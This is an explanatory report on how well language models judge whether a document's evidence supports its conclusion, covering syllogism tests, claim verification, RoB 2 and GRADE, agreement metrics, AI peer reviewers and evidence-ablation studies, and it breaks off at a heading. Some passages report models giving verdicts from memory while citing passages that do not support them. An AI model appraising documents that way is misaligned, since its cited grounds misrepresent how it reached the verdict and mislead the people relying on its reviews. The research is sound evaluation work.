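# How reliably language models judge whether a document's evidence supports its conclusions

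## What it means for evidence to support a conclusion

People increasingly ask language models to judge documents. A journal editor might ask about a submitted paper, or a safety researcher might ask about a developer's account of why its new AI system is safe to release. Either may want to know whether the document's conclusion is true, or whether the evidence in the document supports that conclusion. Evidence supports a conclusion when it gives adequate reason to accept it, whether or not the conclusion is true. Appraisal means judging how well a document's evidence supports its conclusion.

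Medicine has unusually detailed procedures for appraising evidence, because doctors choose treatments based on published trials that may be misleading. Researchers who measure how well language models appraise documents have borrowed much of their vocabulary from medicine.

### Truth and support

A study of whether an evening cup of coffee delays sleep, as it does for most people, could be run carefully or carelessly. In a careful study, researchers would randomly assign 400 adults to ordinary or decaffeinated coffee, keep everyone involved from knowing which is which, and time the onset of sleep with a monitor. In a careless one, they would give ordinary coffee to twelve friends and ask the next morning how they slept. Either study could reach a true or a false conclusion.

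| | Evidence supports the conclusion | Evidence does not support the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| **True conclusion:** evening coffee delays sleep | Careful trial. The coffee group takes 20 minutes longer to fall asleep. | Twelve friends report a slow night. There is no decaffeinated group to compare them with. |
| **False conclusion:** evening coffee brings sleep sooner | Careful trial. By bad luck, the random draw put most of the sound sleepers in the coffee group, and that group falls asleep sooner. | Twelve friends say they dropped off at once. |

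A false conclusion can have good support, though people tend to resist this idea. Random assignment makes badly unbalanced groups unlikely but cannot rule them out, and someone who has only the trial report may be unable to tell that the groups were unbalanced. A reader who knows the earlier research on caffeine may weigh it against the trial and sensibly go on believing that coffee delays sleep. That reader can still grant that the trial, taken alone, supports the opposite conclusion.

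A true conclusion with poor support causes more trouble in practice. The study of twelve friends happened to reach the right answer, so a reader who already knows that answer is liable to accept the study despite its weak evidence. Careful reviewers judge whether a conclusion is true separately from whether the evidence supports it. For example, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, accepted the conclusion of a developer's risk report but found the evidence in it inadequate.

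Language models have met the claim that coffee keeps people awake many times, so the answer is already in their recalled knowledge, meaning what they learned in training and can state without the document. Suppose an examiner writes 100 test documents about coffee, 50 careful studies with the true conclusion and 50 careless studies with the false one. A model that ignores the evidence and checks each conclusion against its recalled knowledge gets all 100 right, the same score as a model that judges the evidence correctly. If the examiner adds 50 careless studies with the true conclusion and 50 careful studies with the false one, the model that ignores the evidence gets every added document wrong and its score drops to 50%. The examiner wants a grounded verdict, one that depends on the evidence supplied and changes when someone removes or alters that evidence.

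Syllogisms, the two-premise arguments of classical logic, allow a clean test of the same confusion because logicians can prove whether the conclusion follows. For example, "Everything with an engine needs oil; cars need oil; so cars have engines" has a true conclusion that doesn't follow from its premises. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025) gave 160 syllogisms to 14 models and labelled each one twice, once for whether the conclusion follows and once for whether it is believable. They compared accuracy on the items where the labels agree (valid and believable, or invalid and unbelievable) with accuracy on the items where they clash. Twelve of the 14 models did better where the labels agree. The average gap was 10.8 percentage points, but it was under 2 points for the strongest models and reached 46.9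 for the weakest. Part of the average gap may have nothing to do with belief, because half of the syllogisms use invented words such as "blargs", and the researchers counted their conclusions as unbelievable even though nobody has any prior belief about blargs.

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, avoided that problem by building 1,280 syllogisms from real categories such as labradors, dogs and canines, so that every conclusion is clearly true or false. Their results for Qwen2.5-32B, a mid-sized Chinese model, fall into the same four cells as the coffee study. When the model had to answer immediately, it correctly classified 100% of the valid arguments with true conclusions and 98% of the invalid arguments with false ones. It correctly classified only 61% of the valid arguments with false conclusions and 67.5% of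 the invalid arguments with true ones, which means it accepted about a third of the invalid arguments whose conclusions were true.

They summarise the confusion in a single number, the average of two gaps in accuracy:

$$CE = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1.00 - 0.61) + (0.98 - 0.675)\big] \approx 0.35$$

A value of 0 means that the truth of the conclusion has no influence on the verdict, and a value of 1 means that it completely determines the verdict. When the researchers had the model reason step by step before answering, the value fell from 0.35 to about 0.10. For a newer model, Qwen3-14B, it fell from 0.21 to 0.01.

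Bertolazzi and colleagues also found one direction in the models' internal activations that corresponds to "valid" and another that corresponds to "true". The two directions are rather similar (a cosine similarity of 0.53 to 0.64, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated), and adding the "true" direction to the activations changed the model's verdicts on validity. So the confusion affects the model's judgment as well as the wording of its answer. Encouragingly, step-by-step reasoning greatly reduced the confusion, though this may not carry over to full documents, since few of them put all their evidence into two short lines as a syllogism does.

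### Four tasks, from narrow to wide

Researchers use tasks of very different breadth to test how well models judge whether evidence supports a conclusion, and a good score on a narrow task is only weak evidence that a model will do well on a broad one.

The narrowest version of this judgment is deciding whether a sentence follows from a passage, which language researchers call textual entailment. Suppose a passage reports that a coffee group took an average of 41 minutes to fall asleep and a decaffeinated group took 21. It follows that the coffee group took longer on average, but not that coffee was the cause. The reader takes the passage as given and has to understand the sentences and apply some logic.

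Claim verification means labelling a claim as supported, refuted or not settled by a given text, three labels that became standard with FEVER, a dataset of claims for checking against Wikipedia. The added difficulty is largely in recognising when the text doesn't settle the claim. A passage on coffee leaves a claim about tea unsettled, even if the model knows from its training whether the claim is true. Real claims also seldom follow strictly from the evidence available. Dougrez-Lewis, Akhter and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs*, broke pairs of claims and evidence into elementary steps of reasoning. Some steps were deductive, so that the conclusion must hold if the evidence does. Others were abductive, so that the reader has to pick the explanation that best fits incomplete evidence. The three commercial models they tested could handle deduction but failed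 consistently at abduction, and having the models write out their reasons did not always help. Newer models may well do better, but the result contrasts with that for syllogisms, where writing out the steps removed most of the error.

Someone who verifies a claim against a text accepts what the text says. If the report on the twelve friends contains the sentence "evening coffee delayed sleep", a model that labels that claim "supported" has followed the rules of the task. Judging whether the study's design permits its conclusion is harder. The appraiser has to think of other explanations for the result (the friends expected a bad night; it was a hot week) and check whether the researchers did anything to exclude them, which requires knowing research methods and noticing what the report leaves out. The appraiser also has to compare the conclusion, word by word, with what the researchers did,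 to catch overreach, a conclusion stated more broadly or more strongly than the study allows. For example, even the careful coffee trial would not justify concluding that coffee causes chronic insomnia or that it delays sleep in children.

A model can't always judge evidence using the document alone. Appraising the evidence from the twelve friends, for example, requires knowing that people who know which treatment they received tend to report what they expect. But the model should not base its verdict on outside knowledge of whether the conclusion is true.

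The broadest question is how certain a whole body of studies makes a conclusion. Twenty trials may each be sound and still disagree. They may also agree because researchers never published disappointing results, in which case the most important evidence is missing from the documents being appraised. The appraiser has to combine the results, decide how closely the people in the trials resemble the people the question is about, and judge how much doubt remains.

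### Risk-of-bias tools and GRADE

Medical reviewers have written procedures for the two wider tasks. For single trials they use risk-of-bias tools, which assess the chance that a study's design or conduct pushed its result away from the truth. Cochrane, an organisation whose reviewers summarise medical trials, prefers the word "risk" because a trial with a flawed method may still have produced an unbiased result. *The Cochrane Collaboration's tool for assessing risk of bias in randomised trials* (Higgins, Altman and colleagues, 2011) adds that reviewers usually cannot know how far bias affected any particular trial. *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial* (Higgins, Savović and colleagues, 2024) describes the current tool, RoB 2, which covers five domains: the randomisation, departures from the intended treatment, missing outcome data, the measurement of the outcome, and selective reporting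 of results. In each domain the reviewer answers fairly factual questions, such as whether staff could have foreseen which treatment the next patient would get. An algorithm turns the answers into a proposed rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk, which the reviewer may overrule with a written reason. The overall rating is at least as bad as the worst domain. Each overall rating applies to one result rather than the whole trial, since researchers can measure deaths at the end of treatment reliably and then lose track of half the patients over the next two years.

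For bodies of evidence the usual method is GRADE, and Cochrane requires it in all its reviews. Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024), in *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, set out how it works. Reviewers rate certainty as high, moderate, low or very low, separately for each outcome. Randomised trials start at high. Studies without random assignment normally start at low, and can move up if, for instance, the effect is very large. Reviewers then consider five reasons for lowering the rating, usually by one level each and by two where the problem is very serious:

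- risk of bias in the studies;
- inconsistency, when results differ widely and nobody can explain why;
- indirectness, when the studies looked at different patients, treatments or outcomes from those in question;
- imprecision, when there were too few participants or events to pin the effect down;
- publication bias, when studies with unwelcome results have probably gone unpublished.

The same set of trials can support different conclusions to different degrees. For example, in a review of nine trials of compression stockings on long flights, the evidence that stockings prevent symptomless blood clots in the deep veins is rated as high. The evidence on clots in surface veins is rated as moderate because the range of plausible effects includes no effect. The evidence on leg swelling is rated as low because the researchers used an unvalidated swelling scale and the people taking the measurements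 knew who had worn stockings.

The rating also determines how strongly reviewers may word a conclusion. *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs*, an overview of medical reviews, gives the standard phrasing: at high certainty a treatment "reduces" a risk, at moderate certainty it "probably reduces" the risk, at low certainty it "may reduce" the risk, and at very low certainty the effects are "very uncertain". A reviewer who writes "reduces" on low-certainty evidence has overstated that evidence by two levels, even if later trials show that the treatment does reduce the risk.

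Small changes in the conclusion can matter as much as changes in the evidence. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of corticosteroids for pneumonia, where the pooled trials show 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 52 fewer to 6 fewer. The whole range shows a benefit, so a reviewer who asks only whether the drugs reduce deaths has no reason to rate the evidence down for imprecision. Another reviewer may ask whether the drugs reduce deaths by an important amount, which they set at 10 per 1,000. The range includes reductions smaller than that, so this reviewer rates the evidence down. If the threshold were 5 per 1,000, the whole range would exceed it and the rating would stay up. The data are the same in each case, so a reviewer can't judge whether a study's evidence is good without knowing what it is supposed to show.

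### How researchers score an appraiser

Researchers score a model's appraisals against reference answers, which usually come from human experts. The most familiar measure is accuracy, the share of all verdicts that match the reference answers. Accuracy can be high even when a reviewer checks nothing. If 20 out of 200 papers contain a serious fault, a reviewer who passes all 200 without reading them is right about 180 and has an accuracy of 90%.

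This reviewer's failure shows up in the detection rate, the share of real faults that a reviewer finds (machine-learning papers call it recall), which is 0 out of 20 here. The false-positive rate is the share of sound papers that a reviewer wrongly flags as faulty. Suppose a second reviewer reads the papers and flags 16 of the 20 faulty ones and 36 of the 180 sound ones. The second reviewer has a detection rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 20%, but an accuracy of 160 out of 200, or 80%, which is ten points lower than that of the reviewer who read nothing.

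The second reviewer wrongly flagged 36 sound papers, which is 20% of all the sound papers and 69% of the 52 papers flagged. The reviewer can look careful or reckless depending on which figure an author reports. Many researchers report precision, the share of flags that are right, which is 31% here. *Can AI Validate Science?* (Javaji, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can pick out the claims in a research paper and the evidence for them. GPT-4-Turbo, now an old model, had a recall of 69% and a precision of 34% in its best results on evidence. It found most of the passages that human annotators had marked, but about two thirds of what it returned was not on their list.

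When a reviewer abstains by declining to give a verdict, accuracy can be calculated over the questions answered or over all the questions. A model that answers 60 questions out of 100 and gets 54 right is 90% accurate on the questions it answered and 54% accurate on the whole set. A verdict of "the text does not settle this" is an answer and can be wrong, though it is easy to mistake for an abstention. Reaching that verdict can take considerable judgment. The RoB 2 instructions allow reviewers to choose "no information" only when the report lacks the details and the circumstances do not allow a reasonable guess. For example, if an experienced trials unit ran a large trial for a drug regulator and the report omits how staff concealed the allocation, the reviewer may still answer "probably yes" when asked whether it was concealed.

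Expert reviewers disagree on ratings such as these. According to BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?*, two people who rate the same evidence might reasonably reach different conclusions. Researchers therefore often compare a model's agreement with a human rater to the agreement between human raters. Simple percentages of agreement are misleading here too, because two raters who both say "low risk" most of the time will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa measures agreement after subtracting the agreement expected by chance.

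Suppose two raters each judge 100 trials as "low risk" or "not low".

| | Rater B: low | Rater B: not low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: low** | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| **Rater A: not low** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 70 + 10 = 80 trials, so raw agreement is 80%. To find the chance agreement, imagine that each rater keeps the same proportions, 80% "low" and 20% "not low", but hands the verdicts out at random. Both would then say "low" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of trials and both would say "not low" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, which makes 68% in all. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance, as a fraction of the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance:

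$$\kappa = \frac{0.80 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = \frac{0.12}{0.32} = 0.375$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If a model that rated every trial "low" replaced Rater B, it would still agree with Rater A on 80 of the 100 trials, the same number as the human who read them all. But chance agreement would also be 80%, so kappa would be 0.

Kappas are hard to compare across sets of trials with different mixes of ratings, because the mix changes how much agreement is expected by chance. If the two raters had both said "low" on 40 trials and both said "not low" on another 40, and had split the remaining 20 evenly as before, raw agreement would again be 80%, but chance agreement would be 50% and kappa 0.6. Kappa also depends on the choice of categories. In their guidance on RoB 2, Higgins and colleagues recommend treating "yes" and "probably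 yes" as the same answer when computing kappa, which ignores much of the disagreement about confidence. Kappa doesn't measure accuracy either, since two raters can agree perfectly while making the same mistake.

Human annotators sometimes agree so little that it changes how a model's score should be interpreted. When Javaji and colleagues had a new group of annotators re-annotate 30 of their 100 papers, the average kappa was 0.66 for identifying claims but only 0.30 for identifying evidence. A model that departs from the reference list of evidence may therefore be doing no worse than a second human annotator would.

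## Three views on how far models' appraisals can be trusted

Researchers disagree about how far to trust models' appraisals, even when the scores are similar. Several teams that build AI reviewers think models are already useful. Other researchers think good scores overstate models' judgment, because a model can reach the right verdict from recalled knowledge or from how a document is written. A third group accepts that models read documents accurately, but finds that they weigh the evidence badly and give weak studies too much credit.

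### Models are already useful

People who defend AI reviewers often begin by arguing that human reviewers are unreliable. The organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, twice had two committees independently review about a tenth of the submissions. Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) cites these experiments as a reason not to grade models by whether they agree with people's verdicts. In medicine, published estimates of how often reviewers agree on a trial's risk of bias range from 16% to 81% (Rose, Bidonde and colleagues, 2025, *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias*).

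Models also find problems that people miss. Kim and colleagues had 45 scientists grade individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists rated an AI reviewer built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 above each paper's best human reviewer, and about a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms were ones that no human reviewer had raised.

They are also cheap. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how AAAI, another large AI conference, produced an AI review of each of 22,977 submissions in under a day, for less than a dollar each. The reviews in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) cost an average of 5.8 cents each at October's list prices. At these prices, models can appraise documents that nobody would otherwise have appraised. *Kurate* (Vowels and Cummins, 2026) presents a system for grading clinical studies in bulk.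 It reads each study alongside related documents, such as its registration and protocol, and links every judgement to the passage it is based on so readers can check it.

A team based mainly in Johannesburg wants to know which microbes cause cancer. With over 1,400 candidate species and more than 100 types of cancer, they have at least 140,000 pairs to investigate. Their paper, *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), reports that adding GPT-5's answers to those of three experts per paper did not measurably reduce agreement. The models were weakest, though, at appraising methods and spotting contradictions, which are a large part of appraisal, and the test covered only 24 papers.

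Rose and colleagues argue that even a mediocre model would save work. Suppose two people rate every trial in a medical review and a third settles their disagreements. If the two agree on 81% of trials, the third rates the other 19%, so the team makes 2.19 ratings per trial. When ChatGPT-4o replaces one of the pair and agrees with the remaining person on 51% of trials, people make 1 + 0.49 = 1.49 ratings per trial. Most of this saving comes from removing a person, and little from the model's skill. Random ratings would have matched the human ones on about 37% of the trials in this study, so with a random-number generator in ChatGPT's place, people would have made 1.63 ratings per trial. The third person also never sees the trials on which the human and the model agree on a wrong rating.

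The speed of improvement is probably a better reason for optimism. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) asked models to pick the sounder of two experiment designs. A model got credit only if it chose correctly with the designs in either order, so guessing would score 25%. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 43%, and the later Opus 5 scored 78%. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), who built a reviewer called Skepthical, planted errors in recent papers and found that the choice of model affected the detection rate more than anything else. Poor results from a 2024 model are therefore weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

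### Good scores overstate the skill

A model can score well without using the evidence, like the one that checked every coffee study against what it recalled. Researchers who hold this view think something similar happens in real tests, because many test documents concern published findings that appeared in the models' training data. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026), models given only the claims, without evidence, labelled them correctly more often than chance on every dataset.

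Being able to recall an answer doesn't prove that a model relied on it, so Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested reliance directly in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*. They removed the evidence a model had cited and asked again (evidence ablation), and the models often kept the same verdict. They concluded that "strong fact-checking performance can still coexist with weak evidence dependency". They also found that ordinary training on correct answers raised a small model's accuracy while making its verdicts depend less on the evidence. Rising scores can therefore mislead, since a new model may remember more than the last one and score higher on familiar material without appraising any better. However, the study tested only small or older models, and a different kind of training largely fixed this problem.

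Some researchers worry as much about models being swayed by a document's appearance as about their relying on memory. *Experiments or Outcomes?* (2026) concludes that models "treat feasibility as surface-level classification rather than as evidence-conditioned judgment". In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), Baumann, Pei and colleagues raised AI reviewers' scores just by having a language model restyle the papers.

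Linking each judgement to a passage, as Kurate does, may not remove the doubt. According to *Cited but Unused* (2026), a model that answers from memory picks a citation that agrees with what it has written, and automatic checkers could not tell such answers from ones that came from the text. A person would have had a better chance, because the cited passages did not contain the figure the model had given. Defenders of Kurate could also reply that if a passage supports a judgement, it doesn't matter how the model reached it. That seems fair for judgements about what a report contains, but many faults are omissions, and there is no passage to cite for those.

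Rose and colleagues raise the same doubt about their own results. Cochrane publishes its reviewers' ratings, so ChatGPT may have memorised some of them. It agreed with the reviewers more often about randomisation than about overall risk. Memorisation could explain this, because the reviews print the randomisation rating clearly, but only some do the same for overall risk. Randomisation is also easier to judge, though, so the difference doesn't show that ChatGPT memorised the ratings.

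The best evidence against this view comes from Zubeldia and colleagues, who used papers posted after every model's training data ended, so the models could not have remembered them. The best reviewers still found 71% of the planted errors in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning. Knowledge of the field did help, as it would help a human referee. Given detailed instructions, single models caught wrong citations more often in machine learning, whose literature they seem to know better, than in astrophysics.

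The planted errors were things like wrong numbers and misquoted sources. Zubeldia and colleagues left out the question of whether a paper's experiments were adequate, partly because it often has no clear right answer to score against.

### Models read well but weigh badly

An appraiser who notices every fault in a study can still reach the wrong verdict by misjudging which faults matter. Suppose a report on evening coffee describes the sleep monitor in detail and openly states that participants chose which coffee to drink. Letting them choose ruins the comparison, because people who sleep badly may avoid ordinary coffee. Ebadian and colleagues found that models tend to reward this kind of detail and candour, and to excuse a flawed method if it is common in the field. One model preferred a flawed design because the flaw was "explicitly disclosed which is preferable to an unspecified procedure".

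The models had often noticed the flaw. One model called excluding failures from a win rate a red flag when it read the sound design first, but wrote that the same exclusion dealt with the problem "perfectly" when it read the flawed design first. Telling models that one of the designs contained a flaw corrected many of their errors, which suggests they had the necessary knowledge but had not applied it.

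Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, reached a similar conclusion in medicine. Using a test called MedEvidence, they gave 24 models the studies behind published Cochrane reviews and asked what the studies showed. The models did worse as the evidence became less certain, and often gave a definite answer where the human reviewers had called the effect uncertain. Polzak and colleagues call this "a lack of scientific skepticism toward low-quality findings", and the problem persisted when they instructed the models to grade the evidence.

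Weighing faults badly can also make a model too harsh. People surveyed after AAAI's trial thought AI reviews were more likely than human ones to overemphasise minor issues, and the scientists in Kim and colleagues' study made the same complaint. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, six AI reviewers read the same 150 papers, and the share they rated as at least a weak accept ranged from 7% to 99%. Part of that spread may reflect how each model uses the rating scale, but the models also disagreed about which papers were better. Kim and colleagues found that different AI reviewers raise the same criticisms far more often than different humans do. If that holds here, the models probably identified many of the same faults but weighted them very differently.

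Models may weigh evidence better than their test results suggest, partly because some of the reference answers are doubtful. Ebadian and colleagues estimate from human checks that about 14% of their pairs contain no clear flaw, mostly because the checkers thought the altered method might be a legitimate alternative. Some of the models' apparent mistakes may therefore be reasonable disagreements. Polzak and colleagues tested models from early 2025 or earlier, and had the full text of only 114 of the 329 studies. For the rest, the models saw only an abstract, which often omits a study's weaknesses, so missing information may explain some of their credulity.

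### Where the views are compatible

Few of these researchers want models to work unsupervised. Kim and colleagues call AI reviewers "complements to, not substitutes for, human reviewers", and AAAI's AI reviews gave no scores and did not replace any human reviews. In *GRADE Meets AI* (2026), Guyatt, who helped to create GRADE and is developing an AI tool for it, describes the goal as "AI facilitated rather than AI taking over", a position that most people on every side could accept. People would make the choices that a rating depends on, such as how large a benefit has to be before it counts as important, and the AI would justify its key decisions so that someone could check them.

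A model can also be useful for finding faults in a document and still be a poor choice for confirming that its evidence is adequate. A person can check a reported fault against the document, so it hardly matters whether the model relied on memory. But if the model reports that the evidence is adequate, the person has nothing in particular to check and can't tell whether the verdict came from memory or from careful reading.

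The same model can also rely on memory for some verdicts and weigh evidence badly in others. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured these two failures separately for risk-of-bias ratings in *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* Depending on the model, 32% to 48% of all its ratings were right without it having picked out the sentences that experts relied on. When models did find those sentences, they still gave the wrong rating 19% to 40% of the time. The first range may overstate how often models were right without good evidence, because it would include ratings based on different but equally good sentences.

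The three views lead to different remedies. People who suspect that models judge from memory want training that forces them to base their verdicts on the evidence. People who blame the way models weigh faults would expect more from instructions that make a model sort faults by severity before it decides. Optimists can reasonably expect better models to solve much of the problem.

### Questions that divide the views

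1. Does the verdict change when someone removes or alters the evidence? A model that retreats to "not settled" once its evidence is gone is using the document. If strong models often fail to retreat, their scores overstate their skill. If verdicts follow changes in a study's results but ignore changes in its design, such as the loss of a control group, then the model is reading the study without weighing it.

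2. Do scores hold up on documents newer than the model's training data? If they do, and each generation improves on fresh material, the optimists are right about the trend. A sharp drop on documents of equal difficulty would mean that the earlier scores owed a good deal to memory.

3. How many of the faults in whole papers do models find, and how often do they raise false alarms? A detection rate as good as that of human referees, with few false alarms, would make models useful however they achieved it. A long and accurate list that buries the fatal fault among typing errors would point to poor weighing.

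4. Once a model has named a serious flaw, does its verdict reflect that flaw? If it approves the study anyway, the trouble is in the weighing. If it can't find the flaw even when someone tells it to look, it lacks either careful reading or knowledge of research methods, and more careful weighing wouldn't help.

5. Do models agree with experts about weak evidence as often as experts agree with each other? Agreement about strong evidence decides little, because a model could reach it by memory, by trusting the abstract or by careful appraisal. Equally close agreement about weak evidence would favour the optimists, provided the model could not have seen the experts' ratings. Ratings that are consistently higher than the experts' would confirm that models give weak studies too much credit.

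6. Does a leading question, one whose wording suggests the answer the asker expects, change the verdict? Does more persuasive writing? The evidence is the same in each case, so a large shift would mean that verdicts depend partly on surface cues. If the model lists the same faults each time and only its overall rating moves, the wording has affected how it weighs the faults and not whether it sees them.

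## Whether the verdict rests on the document or on memory

A model that labels a claim correctly may have used the evidence, its memory of the answer, or both. The verdict is the same in each case, so researchers change the model's input in four main ways and check whether the verdict changes.

| What the researcher does | Example with the coffee trial | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
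| Hides the evidence | Shows only the sentence "evening coffee delays sleep" | How often the model can be right without reading | Whether it relies on memory when it does have the evidence |
| Removes the evidence the model cited | Deletes the sentence with the sleep times and asks again | Whether the verdict needed that sentence | Whether other sentences still support the claim |
| Alters the evidence | Swaps the two groups' sleep times | Whether the text can outweigh memory | Whether the model judged the study or only repeated its result |
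| Uses new documents | Picks a trial published last week | Whether the model can manage without having seen the document | Whether it knew the conclusion from older sources |

### Hiding the evidence

Even before today's language models, systems sometimes reached the right verdict without finding the right evidence. In *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) generated 185,445 claims by altering sentences from Wikipedia, and annotators checked each claim against Wikipedia. The best system at the time labeled 50.9% of claims correctly, but only 31.9% when it also had to find the right evidence.

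A year later, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) reported in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* that classifiers that saw only the claims did about as well on FEVER as the best systems that read the evidence. *FEVEROUS* (2021), which introduced a successor to FEVER, puts such a classifier's accuracy at about 62%, compared with 33% for always choosing the most common label. Reading the evidence still helped in *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), where the model RoBERTa scored 61.5% from the claims alone and 88.9% with the evidence.

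These classifiers were mostly exploiting the wording of the claims. Someone who has to make a true sentence false may just insert "not", so a classifier can learn that claims containing "not" tend to be false. Models trained on FEVER were significantly less accurate on a test set that Schuster and colleagues built without such cues. When FEVEROUS was checked for the same flaw, a claim-only classifier scored 58%, barely above the 56% it would get by always choosing the most common label.

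Today's models also store many facts. In *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026), GPT-4.1, given no evidence, averaged 84.0 out of 100 across nine datasets on a measure that combines precision and recall. Phi-4-mini, a much smaller model, averaged 76.5 with retrieved documents.

The gain from adding evidence varies widely between datasets. According to *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, giving Qwen3-32B the correct evidence raised its accuracy from 64% to 82% on FEVEROUS, from 82% to 85% on ClimateFEVER, and from 64% to 65% on HOVER, whose claims were the hardest for the models. The two small gains probably have different causes. On ClimateFEVER the model was already right about most claims without the evidence, though the reported precision and recall imply that about 72% of the claims share one label, so always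 giving that label would have scored about 72%. On HOVER the model still got about a third of the claims wrong with the evidence, which suggests that it couldn't use it.

A high score without being shown the evidence means that a model could have reached its verdicts from memory. It does not show that it did, because the model may still use the evidence when the document includes it.

### Removing the evidence the model cited

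Deng and colleagues test for reliance on memory more directly, with a procedure they call Fact-Ablated Evaluation:

1. The researcher gives the model a claim and a set of numbered sentences. The model returns a label and the numbers of the sentences that it relied on.
2. The researcher deletes those sentences and asks about the same claim again.
3. The researcher repeats this for four rounds, each time deleting whatever the model has just cited.

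The original text either supports or refutes every claim in the test. Once the evidence is deleted, a model that bases its verdicts on the document should switch to "not enough information". Deng and colleagues still score answers against the original label, so a fall in accuracy is a good sign, and an ideal model's accuracy would fall to zero after the first deletion.

They summarise the fall in three measures, where $a_0$ is the accuracy before any deletion, $a_r$ is the accuracy after round $r$, and $R$ is the number of rounds:

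$$IS = 1-\frac{a_1}{a_0} \qquad ER = 1-\frac{a_R}{a_0} \qquad IO = 1-\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}a_r$$

Immediate sensitivity (IS) is the share of its initial accuracy that a model loses after the first deletion. End-state retention (ER) is the share it has lost by the last round, so despite the name, a high value means the model retained little. Ideal offset (IO) is 1 minus the average accuracy over all rounds after the first deletion. An ideal model scores 1 on all three.

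Suppose a model starts with an accuracy of 0.80, which falls to 0.50, 0.45 and 0.44 over three rounds:

$$IS = 1-\frac{0.50}{0.80} = 0.375 \qquad ER = 1-\frac{0.44}{0.80} = 0.45$$

$$IO = 1-\frac{0.50+0.45+0.44}{3} \approx 0.54$$

This model loses over a third of its accuracy at once and then hardly changes its verdicts, no matter how much evidence is removed. The ideal offset can mislead because it doesn't account for starting accuracy. A poor model that starts at 0.40 and never changes a verdict would score 0 on the first two measures but 0.60 on the third, which is better than the model in the example.

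Deng and colleagues tested models on FEVER, SciFact (claims about science), Climate-FEVER (climate) and Check-COVID (COVID-19). The FEVER results are below, in per cent. The last two rows show one of the models after further training.

| Model | Initial accuracy | Immediate sensitivity | End-state retention | Ideal offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.2 | 54.9 | 78.2 | 71.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 80.8 | 75.2 | 98.3 | 90.7 |
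| Qwen-2.5-32B | 83.2 | 67.0 | 95.5 | 85.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.1 | 43.8 | 67.9 | 62.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 96.2 | 10.8 | 11.0 | 14.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, REAL training | 95.7 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 99.7 |

Deng and colleagues conclude that models without special training rely more on what they remember than on the evidence. Their figures support a weaker conclusion. GPT-4o-mini did keep 45% of its initial accuracy after the sentences it had cited were deleted. But deleting sentences doesn't affect what a model remembers, so verdicts that come from memory should survive all four rounds of deletion, and most of the verdicts did not. On FEVER, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite had kept less than 2% of its initial accuracy by the last round, and Qwen-2.5-32B less than 5%. On the other three datasets, the first four models in the table had all lost more than 92%, except Llama-3.1-8B on Climate-FEVER.

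If a model keeps its verdict after one piece of evidence is deleted but drops it after several are, the verdict probably rested on evidence that remained after the first deletion. For example, an article may mention three times that a band is British, and a model that cites one of those sentences can properly reach the same verdict from another. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that repeated evidence makes it hard to separate reading from recall completely.

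The signs of reliance on memory are strongest for GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B on FEVER, where they kept 22% and 32% of their initial accuracy to the end. FEVER's claims come from Wikipedia, which models have usually seen in training. Someone would still have to read what was left of each text to be sure it no longer settled the claim. Reliance on memory could also go undetected, because a model might judge from memory as long as it can find a sentence to cite and abstain only when none are left.

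Deng and colleagues also looked for signs of memory in a model's neurons. They identified the neurons that together accounted for 90% of the activity when the model checked claims against evidence, then identified the equivalent set when it had only the claims. The two sets overlapped by 73.3%. They interpret the neurons specific to the claim-only task as a trace of recalled knowledge that may compete with the evidence. The finding only weakly supports this interpretation, because both tasks involve understanding a claim and choosing a label, and a difference in active neurons doesn't show which of them determined the verdict.

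In a second analysis, deleting evidence moved the model's internal state towards its state when it saw only the claim. Some movement is inevitable, because each deletion makes the input more like a bare claim. The model with REAL training moved less, but each model lost only the sentences it had cited, and a model that abstains and cites nothing loses no further sentences. The two models therefore received different texts, and the smaller movement may only reflect smaller deletions.

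### Training a model to notice missing evidence

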